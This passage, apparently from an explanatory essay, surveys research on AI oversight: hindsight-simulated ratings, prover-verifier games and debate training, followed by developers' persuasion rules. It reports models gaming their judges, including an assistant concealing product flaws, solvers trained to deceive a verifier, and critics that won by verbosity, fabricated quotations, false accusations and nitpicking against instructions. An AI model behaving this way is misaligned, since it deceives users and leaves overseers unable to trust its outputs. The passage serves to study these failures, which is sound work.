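One remedy is to let raters see what an answer leads to before they rate it. Normally they have to predict how useful the answer will be, and the answer can influence that prediction. A shopping assistant could win a high rating by hiding the fact that a product lacks a feature the customer needs. In *RLHS* (2026), Liang and colleagues first showed raters a simulated outcome, such as the customer discovering after the purchase that the feature is missing. In experiments on shopping, restaurants and online courses, models trained on the resulting ratings served users' real needs better than models trained on immediate ratings.

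Liang and colleagues argue that this can help even if the model being trained also simulates the outcome. That is plausible when the model knows the product's limitations and has merely learned not to mention them. But it wouldn't help if the model didn't know that the woman's drugs interact, because the simulated evening would end with her feeling fine and she would rate the advice highly. The method is therefore better at correcting dishonesty than incompetence.

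Another approach is to train a model to write answers that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner and colleagues did this with primary-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a "helpful" solver to give correct solutions that a small model would accept, and a "deceptive" solver to give wrong solutions that would fool it. The small model learned to tell them apart. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solver's work, although the researchers had not trained it to write for people. However, they became worse at judging the deceptive solver's work, and making the helpful solver's work easier to follow reduced its accuracy somewhat.

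The training also needed an answer key, so the small model learned to check the kind of solutions that someone could already mark. Making answers look easy to check is not enough. When Kenton and colleagues had their model set out its solutions in numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower than before and then deteriorated quickly.

Their main remedy was debate. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another copy criticised it, and the weaker judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The critic gained whatever the solver lost. The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on new problems.

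| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge who saw only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who saw the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain of about two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more in practice, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training. Unlike the experiments that only compared verdicts, this experiment shows what happens when both sides adapt to the judge over long training.

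In early trials without a length limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing more, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They think that without such restrictions, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge.

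When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reviews to 50 words, the critic began to bluff. It made up quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem and put its accusations in capitals. Letting the solver reply helped the judge considerably, bringing accuracy close to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. But the solver's replies became accusatory too.

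Kenton and colleagues found that by the end of training, the judge's rewards influenced models' behavior more than their instructions did. Critics told to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws learned to nitpick, just like critics told to attack. In another test, solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction because correct solutions earned more reward.

The same model played both parts. It learned to solve problems more accurately, but also to mislead the judge about solutions it was criticising. Training by debate can therefore improve a model's answers without making the model more honest. Users would have reason to trust this model's own solutions more, but not its criticisms of other people's solutions.

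According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that solvers became more accurate during debate training, but the critics in their experiment increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that experiment's easier problems. It isn't clear how either result would carry over to medical or political advice, where final answers are harder to mark and a misleading argument may be harder to distinguish from a sound one.

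The judge may also limit how much a better critic can help, since a model can know the answer and still struggle to get a judge to accept it. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to decide accurately whether a solution was right when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

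### Developers' rules on persuasion

Some developers have also written down how their models may influence people. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. Influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own by manipulating them, concealing relevant facts or using selective emphasis.

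These rules allow one-sided writing when someone asks for it. Anthropic's constitution distinguishes sincere statements from performances such as persuasive essays, so a model that defends an assigned side in a debate is not necessarily breaking it. The woman who asks whether she can take two drugs did not ask for a performance, so the rules on honest advice apply to the answer she gets.

She could recognise some violations on her own, such as flattery, threats or false urgency, but to recognise others she would need facts she doesn't have. Suppose the chatbot urges her to think of her children before taking both tablets. That appeal is accurate and relevant if the drugs interact dangerously, but manipulative if they are safe together. She also can't see what the chatbot has left out, or why.

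Testers can learn more by applying the earlier test for integrity to many conversations. They could ask the same question thousands of times, changing only what the user hopes to hear or which product earns the pharmacy the most. If the answers change with the user's hopes or the pharmacy's profits, the testers have evidence of bias, even if they don't know which answers are right.

Asking the model why it gave an answer would be a poor substitute, because the judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested gave reasons that left out the labels affecting their verdicts. An AI judge could read the conversations, but it might accept a plausible explanation for each answer. The comparison would also miss a chatbot that misled everyone in the same way, so someone would still have to check its answer against the manufacturer's leaflet.
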